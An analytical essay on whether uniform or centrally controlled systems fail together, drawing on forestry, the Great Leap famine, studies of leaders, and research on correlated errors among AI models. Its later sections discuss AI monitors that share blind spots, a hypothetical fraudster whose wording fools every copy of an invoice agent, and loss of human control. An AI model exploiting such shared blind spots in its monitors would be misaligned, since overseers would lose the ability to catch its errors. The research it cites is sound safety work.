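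The case is weaker evidence against a single controller than it first appears, because uniform planting can spread and fail without one. Eighteenth-century Germany was divided into many independent states, and the method spread among them because it seemed profitable. Private owners plant spruce for the same reason. Organikos' *The New Forestry In Germany* (2022) quotes a *Science* article about a couple who bought nearly 500 hectares of forest in eastern Germany in 2002, including rows of spruce they planned to cut and sell. One hillside was still green and shady in about 2017, but four years later it was exposed to the sun and covered in brambles, part of a huge dieback triggered by climate change.

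### How a poor harvest became the Great Leap famine

In 1958, Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialize China rapidly. The famine that followed from 1959 to 1961 killed between 16.5 and 45 million people, most of them in the countryside.

China's grain production per person fell by about 15% in 1959. Bad weather was part of the cause, but the government had also moved workers from farms to industry, and collective farming gave those who remained little reason to work hard. A fall of that size should not have killed millions. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, calculate that after the state had taken its share, the countryside still had enough grain for 2,329 kilocalories per person per day. That is almost three times the 804 they estimate was needed to prevent mass starvation, averaged over people of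 all ages, so the famine must have come from the way the food was distributed.

The central government tried to take all the grain that villagers did not need for food or seed. It set each area's quota in advance, usually from harvest figures that were at least two years old, and did not lower it if the new harvest was poor. About seven people at the top of the Communist Party made nearly all the decisions about procurement, in a huge country with bad roads and few telephones. Local officials sometimes hid part of the harvest to keep it and sometimes exaggerated it to impress their superiors, and the quotas were fixed partly to give them less reason to do either.

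Meng and colleagues use an invented country to show what such a system does. The country has two farming regions and a city, each of which needs 100 tons of grain. The state expects an occasional bad year and sets its quotas so that everyone eats equally well on average. It takes 106 tons from region A and 29 from region B every year.

| | Region A | Region B | City |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harvest in a normal year | 250 tons | 170 tons | 0 |
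| Left to eat | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Harvest in a bad year, 20% lower | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Left to eat | 94 | 107 | 134 |

In the bad year the country still grows 336 tons, enough to give each region 112 tons if officials divided it again. Instead, the most productive region starves because it lost the most grain, 50 tons against 34, and its quota stayed the same.

The real famine followed this pattern. In the 19 provinces that Meng and colleagues studied, people in more productive areas were more likely to die, which was not true in ordinary years. Official harvest figures from the period are unreliable, so Meng's team estimated harvests from weather, soil, land area and population. They also checked the pattern across 511 counties by counting how many people born in each year were still alive in 1990. Political zeal did not explain the pattern, because the more radical provinces tended to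 be less productive.

They attribute 32 to 43% of the deaths to the rigid quotas. By this rough calculation, most of the deaths had other causes, including the campaign's other policies. An earlier study that they cite attributes about 16% to the radicalism of provincial leaders.

The government also removed the usual ways of surviving a bad harvest by banning private grain reserves and private markets and stopping peasants from moving elsewhere. Irish laborers in the 1840s starved near food they could not afford, but many could leave. The Chinese government had also damaged its own ability to notice the problem. A purge in 1957 had removed many of its statisticians, and Mao had cut the meetings of the party's top committee from twice a week to six times a year. When the defense minister, Peng Dehuai, warned of possible famine in July 1959, the other leaders did not lower the quotas.

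The government did not respond systematically until the summer of 1960, after much of the dying was over. It let households store and cook their own food again and sometimes ignored the black market. In 1961 it ended the famine by sending large amounts of grain to the countryside. This used up 30 million tons of reserves, and China went from exporting grain to importing it. At 804 kilocalories a day, 30 million tons would keep more than 360 million people alive for a year, so the central government could have stopped the disaster well before it did. It could also buy grain from foreign farmers who had not been under its orders, an option a world government would not have.

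The provinces failed because they shared a rule, not because they were alike. Their harvests and death rates differed enormously, and the rule did the most harm where the land was best. In the terms of the opening section, this was a single point of failure rather than a monoculture.

More than 60% of the twentieth century's famine deaths occurred in economies without markets, although well under half of the world's people lived in them. Meng and colleagues see signs that the mechanism behind China's famine also operated in the Soviet famine of 1932 and 1933, which killed up to 6.5 million people. There too, the regions that grew the most food had the highest death rates.

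### Why centralized organizations vary more

Disasters like these could mean that central control makes decisions worse, or only that it makes them more extreme. *The Quality of Managers in Centralized Versus Decentralized Organizations* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1991) gives a reason to expect more extreme results even if the average stays the same. In its model, each boss appoints the next boss and all the subordinates, and good bosses are better than bad ones at recognizing good people.

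Suppose a good boss picks a good person 90% of the time and a bad boss does so 30% of the time. In the long run, the share of bosses who are good (z) settles where each generation reproduces it:

z = 0.9z + 0.3(1 − z), so z = 75%.

Now compare two managers who run separate organizations with two who work in one organization, where the same boss appointed both.

| | Two organizations | One organization |
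| --- | --- | --- |
| Both managers are good | 56% | 63% |
| One is good | 38% | 24% |
| Neither is good | 6% | 13% |

The average is 1.5 good managers either way, but a single boss doubles the chance of having none. The gap grows with the number of managers. With ten, the chance that all are bad is about one in a million if they run separate organizations, and 0.7% if one boss chose them all.

Separate organizations do better if one good manager is enough to prevent most disasters, but a single organization does better if good managers achieve little unless they work together.

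Sah and Stiglitz also compare two ways for a pair of managers to approve projects. In the centralized organization both managers have to agree, while in the decentralized one either can approve a project alone. If good and bad managers approve equally many projects, the decentralized organization earns more when they approve fewer than half, because a good project gets a second chance. The centralized one earns more when they approve over half, because the second manager stops some of the bad projects. Central approval is therefore most useful for stopping projects that should never go ahead, such as a weapon that could destroy everyone.

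Sah and Stiglitz acknowledge that their model exaggerates a boss's power, since subordinates in it have no say in appointments. Courts, parties and parliaments often constrain real leaders. If the theory is right, who leads should matter more where those checks are weak.

### Leaders and economic growth

*Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) tested whether national leaders affect economic growth by studying leaders who died in office from illness or accident, at times that had nothing to do with the economy. The timing matters because a recession can bring down a leader as easily as a leader can cause a recession, so a simple comparison of good and bad leaders would be misleading. The data covered 130 countries from 1945 to 2000 and included 57 usable deaths. The study compared growth in the five years before each death with growth in the five years after, leaving out the year of the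 death.

Growth changed more after these deaths than at other times. The results imply that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. The effect was 2.1 points among autocrats and was particularly strong in countries without political parties or a legislature. Jones and Olken detected no effect in democracies.

China's economy grew by 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% a year after he died in 1976. In Mozambique, where Samora Machel had nationalized all private land, the economy shrank by 7.7% a year until he died in a plane crash in 1986, then grew by 2.4% a year. But across all 57 deaths the average change was almost zero, because growth fell about as much after some deaths as it rose after others. Sah and Stiglitz's model predicts this pattern, since concentrating power makes results more variable without changing their average.

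The finding about democracies is less certain, because only 22 of the leaders who died had governed democracies. A modest effect could easily go undetected in so small a group.

*History's Masters* (Ottinger and Voigtländer, 2025) reached a similar conclusion by examining 399 rulers of 13 European states between 1000 and 1800. Kings inherited the throne regardless of ability, and generations of marriage between relatives had left some less able than others, more or less at random. States performed better and expanded their borders under more capable rulers. But where a parliament limited the ruler's power, his ability made no difference to how the state performed.

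Growth also varies more among dictatorships in general. Bet On It's *Democracy, Dictatorship, and the Variance of Growth* cites a 2002 study that found the variance of growth to be 4.5 times as large among dictatorships as among democracies, which makes the standard deviation about 2.1 times as large. If growth in democracies followed a bell curve with an average of 2% and a standard deviation of 3 points, a democracy's economy would shrink by more than 7% about once in 740 years. With the same average and 2.1 times the standard deviation, it would happen about once in 13 years.

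The 2002 study used doubtful figures for the Communist countries, but longer records show the same pattern. *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes* covers more than 180 states, with data going back to 1789. Growth varied more among autocracies than among democracies, both between countries and within them over time.

Some of the variation is favorable. The Loop's *Playing the long game* favors democracy but accepts that few democracies have ever grown as fast as China has in recent decades. But a boom under a dictator is poor evidence that the dictator caused it. Easterly and Pennings, in *Shrinking dictators*, find that average growth during a leader's time in office is a poor guide to that leader's contribution, especially in autocracies, where growth fluctuates more for other reasons.

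The kind of autocracy seems to matter as well. Marginal Revolution's *Personalism and the returns to democracy* (2025) reproduces the abstract of a working paper that separates dictatorships with established institutions from those that depend on one person. The paper uses eight sets of growth figures, eight definitions of autocracy and six measures of personal rule. Where these showed autocracies growing more slowly than democracies, the difference came mostly from the personal dictatorships. Growth under institutionalized dictatorships was statistically indistinguishable from growth in democracies.

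This supports the earlier point that checks can make a controller safer, and suggests that the checks need not be democratic. It also shows why a world of many autocracies is less risky than a world with one. When Mao's policies failed, Singapore and Taiwan were growing quickly nearby, and his successors could see what had worked there. A world autocracy would have the same wide range of possible results, but the world would get only one of them at a time and have nothing to compare it with.

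### Unified China and divided Europe

China spent much of the past two thousand years under a single government, while Europe after Rome never did. *Unified China and Divided Europe* (Ko, Koyama and Sng, 2018) attributes the difference to the direction of outside threats. China's main danger was invasion from the steppe to the north, which a single large state could best resist. Europe faced several smaller threats from different sides, so its states had less reason to unite.

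*Unified China; Divided Europe*, an earlier version of the paper by Ko, Koyama and Sng, estimates that each additional nomadic attack per decade made Chinese unification about 6% more likely in the long run. Eastern Europe, also exposed to the steppe, developed larger empires than western Europe.

A single state doesn't need an army to defend itself against its own provinces, so China could tax its people less than European rulers did, and its population grew faster in peacetime. But China was more vulnerable when something went badly wrong, and its population growth was more volatile.

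One large shock can cancel out a long period of faster growth. For example, a hypothetical population that grows by 0.5% a year will be 2.7 times as large after 200 years, while one that grows by 0.3% will be 1.8 times as large. If the first loses a third of its people once during that time, it also ends up at 1.8 times its original size.

Ko and colleagues' explanation makes their comparison harder to interpret. If nomadic attacks caused China to unite and also killed large numbers of people, China's population would have been volatile even if unity had done no harm. The comparison also covers only two cases, China and Europe, which differed in their rivers, crops and diseases as well as their politics.

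### What division has cost

Europe's division led to higher taxes, but it also led to wars that did worse harm. The Thirty Years' War, which drew in most of the continent's major powers, killed perhaps a fifth of the people in the German lands between 1618 and 1648. The Second World War killed roughly 60 to 80 million people, more than the highest estimate for the Great Leap famine. A fair comparison has to include these wars as harms of division if it includes that famine as a harm of central control.

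A single government does not always prevent war. The Taiping civil war, which began in 1850, killed at least 20 million people within the Chinese empire. It illustrates the objection that unification may turn wars between states into civil wars.

Large states can also move food from places with a good harvest to places with a bad one. When drought ruined crops around Beijing in 1743, Qing dynasty officials brought in grain from state granaries and other provinces, and largely prevented mass starvation. A larger territory usually spreads the risk of a bad harvest more widely, much as having many holdings protects an investor. Trade between independent states can also spread this risk, but neighbors may stop selling when everyone is short, as Belgium did when it banned food exports in 1845.

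The Qing relief and the Great Leap famine both happened in a unified, autocratic China with state granaries. Officials in 1743 responded to the actual harvest, while those in 1959 kept to quotas they had set from old figures. Central control made a large response possible in both cases, but only the Qing leaders learned of the shortage in time and believed the reports.

Some dangers call for coordinated action everywhere, and people have occasionally managed this without a world ruler. The World Health Organization stepped up its campaign against smallpox in 1967, with support from both the United States and the Soviet Union, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia ten years later. Countries' interests agreed in this case because none of them gained from keeping smallpox. Cooperation is harder on disarmament or pollution, where a country that acts may lose out to those that don't.

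### Do states become more fragile with age?

If institutions rot, as Hanson fears, old states should be more likely to end than young ones. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The vulnerability of aging states* using survival analysis, a method also used to study how people's risk of death changes with age. For each age, the method estimates what share of the states that reached it ended soon afterward.

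Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) describes a study of 324 premodern states over five thousand years. A state's risk of ending rose steeply for about the first two centuries and then leveled off. An adult human's risk of death, by contrast, doubles every six or seven years and never levels off in the same way. A second database of 291 states gave similar results, according to Resilience.

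An earlier study of 42 empires up to the year 600 found no effect of age on an empire's risk of ending. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* notes that this study omitted all later empires and some from its own period. The larger samples are better evidence, but incomplete records could affect them too. A kingdom that lasted 15 years may have left no trace, and if many such kingdoms are missing, young states will look safer than they were. This could explain some of the early rise in risk, though probably not a rise that continues for two centuries.

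The leveling off is also ambiguous. Suppose half of all new states are fragile, with a 20% chance of ending each decade, and half are sturdy, with a 5% chance. The average risk starts at 12.5%. After 50 years most of the fragile states have ended, and the average risk among the survivors is about 9.5%, even though no single state's risk has changed. Because of this sorting, the average risk in real data could level off even while individual states were still getting weaker.

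Scheffer and colleagues suggest several possible causes of the early rise, including environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and institutions that let a few people exploit the rest. They did not measure which of these causes was responsible. Growing complexity is close to what Hanson means by rot. Tim Kohler, an archaeologist on the team, adds that droughts and other outside shocks are often only triggers, and that their effect depends on what is already happening inside a society.

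An aging effect would make a world government considerably more likely to fail over the long run. If its chance of failing were 5% in the first century, 10% in the second and 15% in every later one, it would have a 77% chance of failing at least once in a thousand years, compared with 40% if the chance stayed at 5%. These percentages are invented, and modern states differ too much from ancient ones for the failure rates of one to apply to the other.

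### Limits of the historical comparison

Most of this evidence concerns autocracy, which is different from unity. Jones and Olken compared leaders with and without checks on their power, but almost every country in their sample existed alongside many others. Ko and colleagues compared a unified region with a divided one, but absolute monarchs ruled much of divided Europe. Since independence, India has been large, unified and democratic. A world government could resemble India more than Mao's China, and the studies of dictators would then be a poor guide to its performance.

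None of the studies measured how similar people's values or institutions were, either. They provide evidence about the effects of one person or office having too much power, but almost none about the effects of everyone agreeing.

The historical record also has a selection bias. Growth figures exist mainly for countries that held together well enough to collect them, so the worst collapses are often missing. This probably makes the variation among badly governed countries look smaller than it was. The record could not include a case in which humanity destroyed itself, because nobody would be left to record it.

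Above all, every past empire had other societies outside it. When the Ming dynasty fell in 1644, the Manchus came in from the northeast and established Qing rule, under which China's population eventually grew larger than ever. The western half of the Roman Empire collapsed in the fifth century, but the eastern half lasted almost another thousand years and preserved much of Greek literature. Scheffer and colleagues' data would count both the Ming and the western empire as states that ended, yet other people were ready to take over the territory or preserve what was valuable. Nobody has seen whether or how a large civilization recovers when no other society is left to conquer it, trade with it or teach it.

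## Do AI systems built alike fail together?

Every ruler on record depended on officials who each had their own weaknesses. An AI controller could instead run a government with millions of copies of one model. Any flaw in the model would then be present in every office, just as every Gros Michel banana plant was susceptible to Panama disease.

A world without a controller could have the same problem if most people relied on a few nearly identical models. American farmers in 1970 bought many different corn hybrids, but most of the hybrids had the same cytoplasm. Models from competing companies might also be more alike than they appear.

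*Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026) compares AI to Germany's spruce plantations. One culture's assumptions dominate the training data, and models trained on other models' output gradually lose the variety of the original material. The comparison doesn't show that AI systems fail together, but researchers can test directly whether they do, which is rarely possible with a claim about civilizations.

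### How a better algorithm can make everyone worse off

A crop monoculture usually does well until a new disease arrives. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a shared algorithm can do harm even without such a shock. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same applicants. Each firm can have its own recruiter rank the applicants or use an algorithm, which is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available.

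Suppose one of three applicants is outstanding and the other two are equally ordinary. A recruiter ranks the outstanding applicant first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. For the algorithm, the figures are 65%, 20% and 15%.

If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the top two names on one list, so they find the outstanding applicant 85% of the time. If both use their own recruiters, the first firm succeeds 60% of the time. When it fails, the second succeeds 70% of the time, because its recruiter either ranks the outstanding applicant first (60%) or ranks that applicant just behind the person the first firm has already hired (10%). The total is

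0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 88%.

The table gives one firm's chance of hiring the outstanding applicant.

| | Rival uses its own recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm uses its own recruiter | 44% | 42.25% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 47.5% | 42.5% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it, and each ends up with a 42.5% chance instead of 44%. A second, independent list gives another chance to someone missed on the first.

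Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that such an algorithm exists for any level of recruiter accuracy if two conditions hold. First, when two independent lists disagree about first place, a list's top name must still be better, on average, than its second. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when its rival uses a less accurate ranking.

The losses in their examples are small. In one case with three candidates, the loss is about 4%, and in another with three firms, each firm's average result falls from 0.552 to 0.551. A good enough algorithm removes the problem. If it ranked the outstanding applicant first 70% of the time and last 10% of the time, two firms sharing it would succeed 90% of the time. With some patterns of error, sharing a ranking makes no difference or helps.

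Hedden and Raghavan cited the result that free choice preserves at least half of the best possible outcome. It comes from *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) and assumes that a ranking is more likely than not to put any two candidates in the right order. If bias can violate this assumption without limit, the possible loss is also unlimited. The guarantee is therefore least useful against severe bias, which critics of monoculture fear most.

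### How often different models make the same mistake

Researchers can measure shared mistakes by taking the questions that two models both got wrong and counting how often the models chose the same wrong answer. If a question has three wrong options and the models choose among them at random, they will match a third of the time.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, did this with two large collections of exam questions. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) did the same with questions about images and estimated the chance level by shuffling the models' answers between questions.

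| | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | By chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kim and colleagues, first collection | 349 | 12,032, mostly with ten options | 42% | 13% |
| Kim and colleagues, second collection | 71 | 14,042, with four options | 60% | 33% |
| *Auditing VLM Benchmarks* | 3 | 1,500 | 64–74% | 26–27% |

Some of this agreement has explanations other than the models being built alike. One wrong option may be more tempting than the others, to people as well as models. The answer key may also be wrong. On 134 of the 1,500 image questions, every usable answer was the same option, which the key marked as incorrect, so some of those answers may be correct. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) raises the same possibility about science questions on which models from different companies confidently chose the same answer, which was marked wrong.

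Faulty answer keys do not explain all shared errors, though. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that 15 small models, when asked for rough numerical estimates, tended to miss on the same questions and in the same direction. Removing the 5.5% of questions with suspicious answer keys changed the shared error by only about 5%.

Averaging several answers from copies of one model removes the part of the error that varies at random. But in the same experiment, the errors of two answers from one model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for two different models. By the portfolio formula, any number of copies would be equivalent to at most 1.1 independent estimates, and any number of different models to at most 1.7. A few questions with enormous answers probably inflate both correlations, but using different models clearly helps less than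 their number suggests.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, reached a similar result with nine models from seven makers. They judged whether one sentence followed from another, and the majority opinion of 100 people counted as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was worth

9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

independent votes. Panels of ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8, although the comparison favors people somewhat because their majority defined the right answer. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. Independent models would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

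Li, Yu and Li (2026) found in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* that 32 models provided only about two independent votes by one measure. Choosing models for their differences worked better than adding more. Replacing at most two of the five or seven most accurate models with individually weaker ones that made different mistakes raised another measure of diversity by 25 to 56% and slightly improved the group's accuracy.

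A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but voting could not reveal which one.

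### When every model fails

The correlation between pairs of models does not determine how often all of them fail at once. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and the errors of any two are uncorrelated. If the three are fully independent, all three are wrong on one question in eight. But if the third is wrong exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong, the pairs are still uncorrelated, and all three are wrong on one question in four.

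Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, looked for shared failures among 67 models from 21 makers. All 67 got the same 17 of 330 math problems wrong, or 5.2%, compared with the 2.3% predicted from their pairwise correlations. With so few problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8%, and a few errors in the answer key would narrow the gap. Still, no method of choosing among the models' answers could have solved those problems, which makes such failures the AI version of systematic risk.

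### Are more capable models more alike?

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. They corrected for the agreement that accuracy alone produces. For example, two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. They also compared each model only with similarly capable ones from other developers. Models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty was not the main explanation.

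The trend may not apply to every task or to the newest models. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tested 12 models on common-sense problems and found a lot of overlap among the failures of the weaker open-weight models, which anyone can download. Claude Opus 4.7, a much more capable model, was the least like the others. This is one small test against two large ones, but the large ones used multiple-choice exams and models that have since been replaced.

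Even if better models are more alike, they may fail together less often because they fail less often overall. If two models are each wrong with probability *p*, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both are wrong is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

If two weak models are each wrong on 40% of questions and their errors have a correlation of 0.2, both are wrong on 21% of questions. If two strong models are each wrong on 10% and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, both are wrong on only 6.4%. But the second weak model correctly answers 48% of the questions the first gets wrong, while the second strong model correctly answers only 36%. As models improve, they may share fewer mistakes, but using one to check another may catch a smaller share of the mistakes they still make.

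Using models from different makers does not reliably prevent shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 open-weight models from five families, judging from each model's internal activity whether it accepted a claim as true. Choosing two models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly under another method of reading the models' internal activity.

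The formula explains why the benefit was so small. If each model accepts 20% of false claims, reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the share that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving each model's error rate while keeping the correlation at 0.36 lowers that share to 4.2%.

Models from different makers can also fail alike. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most similar pairs consisted of models from different makers.

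### Shared software and shared control

The CrowdStrike outage of July 19, 2024, shows how uniformity, connectedness and central control can combine to cause a failure, because computers that lacked any one of the three escaped it.

| Computer | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Windows with CrowdStrike, and it downloaded the update | It crashed |
| Windows without CrowdStrike | It kept working |
| Mac or Linux with CrowdStrike | It kept working |
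| Windows with CrowdStrike, but offline until the company withdrew the update | It worked when it went back online |

The 8.5 million computers that crashed were less than 1% of all Windows machines. The crashes caused so much disruption because airlines, hospitals and other large organizations depended on those computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not stay on long enough to download a correction, so technicians had to delete the file by hand, often one machine at a time. According to the company, more than 97% of its Windows installations were back online by July 25.

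AI models can share a flaw whether or not one company controls them all. When customers use a model over the internet, its maker can change it for all of them at once, so a bad change could spread as quickly as CrowdStrike's file. Users of an open-weight model can keep their own copies, so its maker cannot break those copies with a bad update or repair a flaw they share.

Releasing updates in stages reduces the danger from central control. If CrowdStrike had sent its file to 1% of the affected computers first, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Staged release works only for faults that appear quickly. The Texas cytoplasm in American corn would have passed a trial lasting several years, because the fungus that attacked it had not yet arrived.

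### Groups of AI agents

Many organizations now give related tasks to several AI agents, programs that use a model to act with little supervision. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) describe six ways such a group can fail even when one organization controls every agent. One is "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs. Because this comes from uniformity, it can happen even if the agents never communicate. They list it separately from "conformity bias", in which agents reinforce each other's errors through their connections.

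Suppose a company uses three copies of one agent to check each invoice in turn. A fraudster who finds wording that deceives the first copy can use it to deceive the other two.

Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* (2026) points out that this kind of failure looks like success because every agent confidently gives the same answer. It recommends treating unanimous agreement in unfamiliar or ambiguous cases as a possible warning sign and adding checks by people or fixed rules. It relies mainly on the study by Kim and colleagues, so it does not independently confirm how common the problem is.

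Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial test for errors that works even when nobody knows the right answer. An auditor can ask a model whether 61 is larger than 72 and, separately, whether 61 is smaller. If the model answers yes to both, one of the answers must be wrong. But if it gets both answers backwards, the answers are consistent and the test misses the errors.

### Requisite variety

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. One of its four requirements for control is "requisite variety", a term from cybernetics, the study of control and communication. It means having enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which includes acting in time, in the right place and with enough force.

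More copies of a model provide more labor, but not more kinds of response. If a civilization may face ten kinds of crisis and its model can handle nine, a million copies can handle only the same nine. A second model helps only if it can handle the tenth. The insurance hypothesis in ecology similarly depends on species responding differently to the same conditions. The evidence on shared mistakes suggests that a second model would often fail at the same crisis as the first.

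Chin and colleagues also argue that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. If farms, hospitals and banks depended on similar AI systems, or on a single model, one shared failure could leave people unable to get food, medicine or money.

### The case for identical systems

Identical systems also have advantages. Engineers can concentrate their testing on one model, and a repair that works for one copy should work for all of them, an option that growers of Cavendish bananas don't have. Hedden and Raghavan described a similar advantage for detecting discrimination in a single hiring algorithm.

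The value of this advantage depends on where flaws come from. Suppose each model has a 50% chance of containing a dangerous flaw, and spending the world's whole testing budget on one model would reveal an existing flaw 90% of the time. If ten makers each had a tenth of the budget, each would find an existing flaw in its own model only 21% of the time. The table assumes that each model has the same number of users.

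| | Average share of users exposed to a flaw | Chance that all users are exposed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One model | 5% | 5% |
| Ten models with unrelated flaws | 40% | 0.01% |
| Ten models with one flaw from a shared source | 40% | 5% |

Ten models with unrelated flaws expose many more people on average, but they almost never expose everyone. As with the five banks, whether this is better depends on how much worse a total failure would be. If the flaw comes from a shared source, such as training data that all ten makers used, using ten models gives no protection against total failure and spreads the testing too thinly. Reality probably falls between the last two rows.

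If the makers in the last row shared their test results, all ten could fix the flaw once one of them found it, and the average share of users exposed would fall from 40% to 5%. Makers whose models have unrelated flaws would gain much less from sharing.

A flaw that engineers can repair everywhere is less dangerous than an incurable crop disease, but someone must still be able to make the repair. CrowdStrike's customers recovered within days because their technicians had working phones, other computers and knowledge that did not depend on the crashed machines. If engineers relied on a single AI model to find and fix its own faults, it might be unable to detect the one they were looking for. They would need people or a different kind of system that could still find and fix it.
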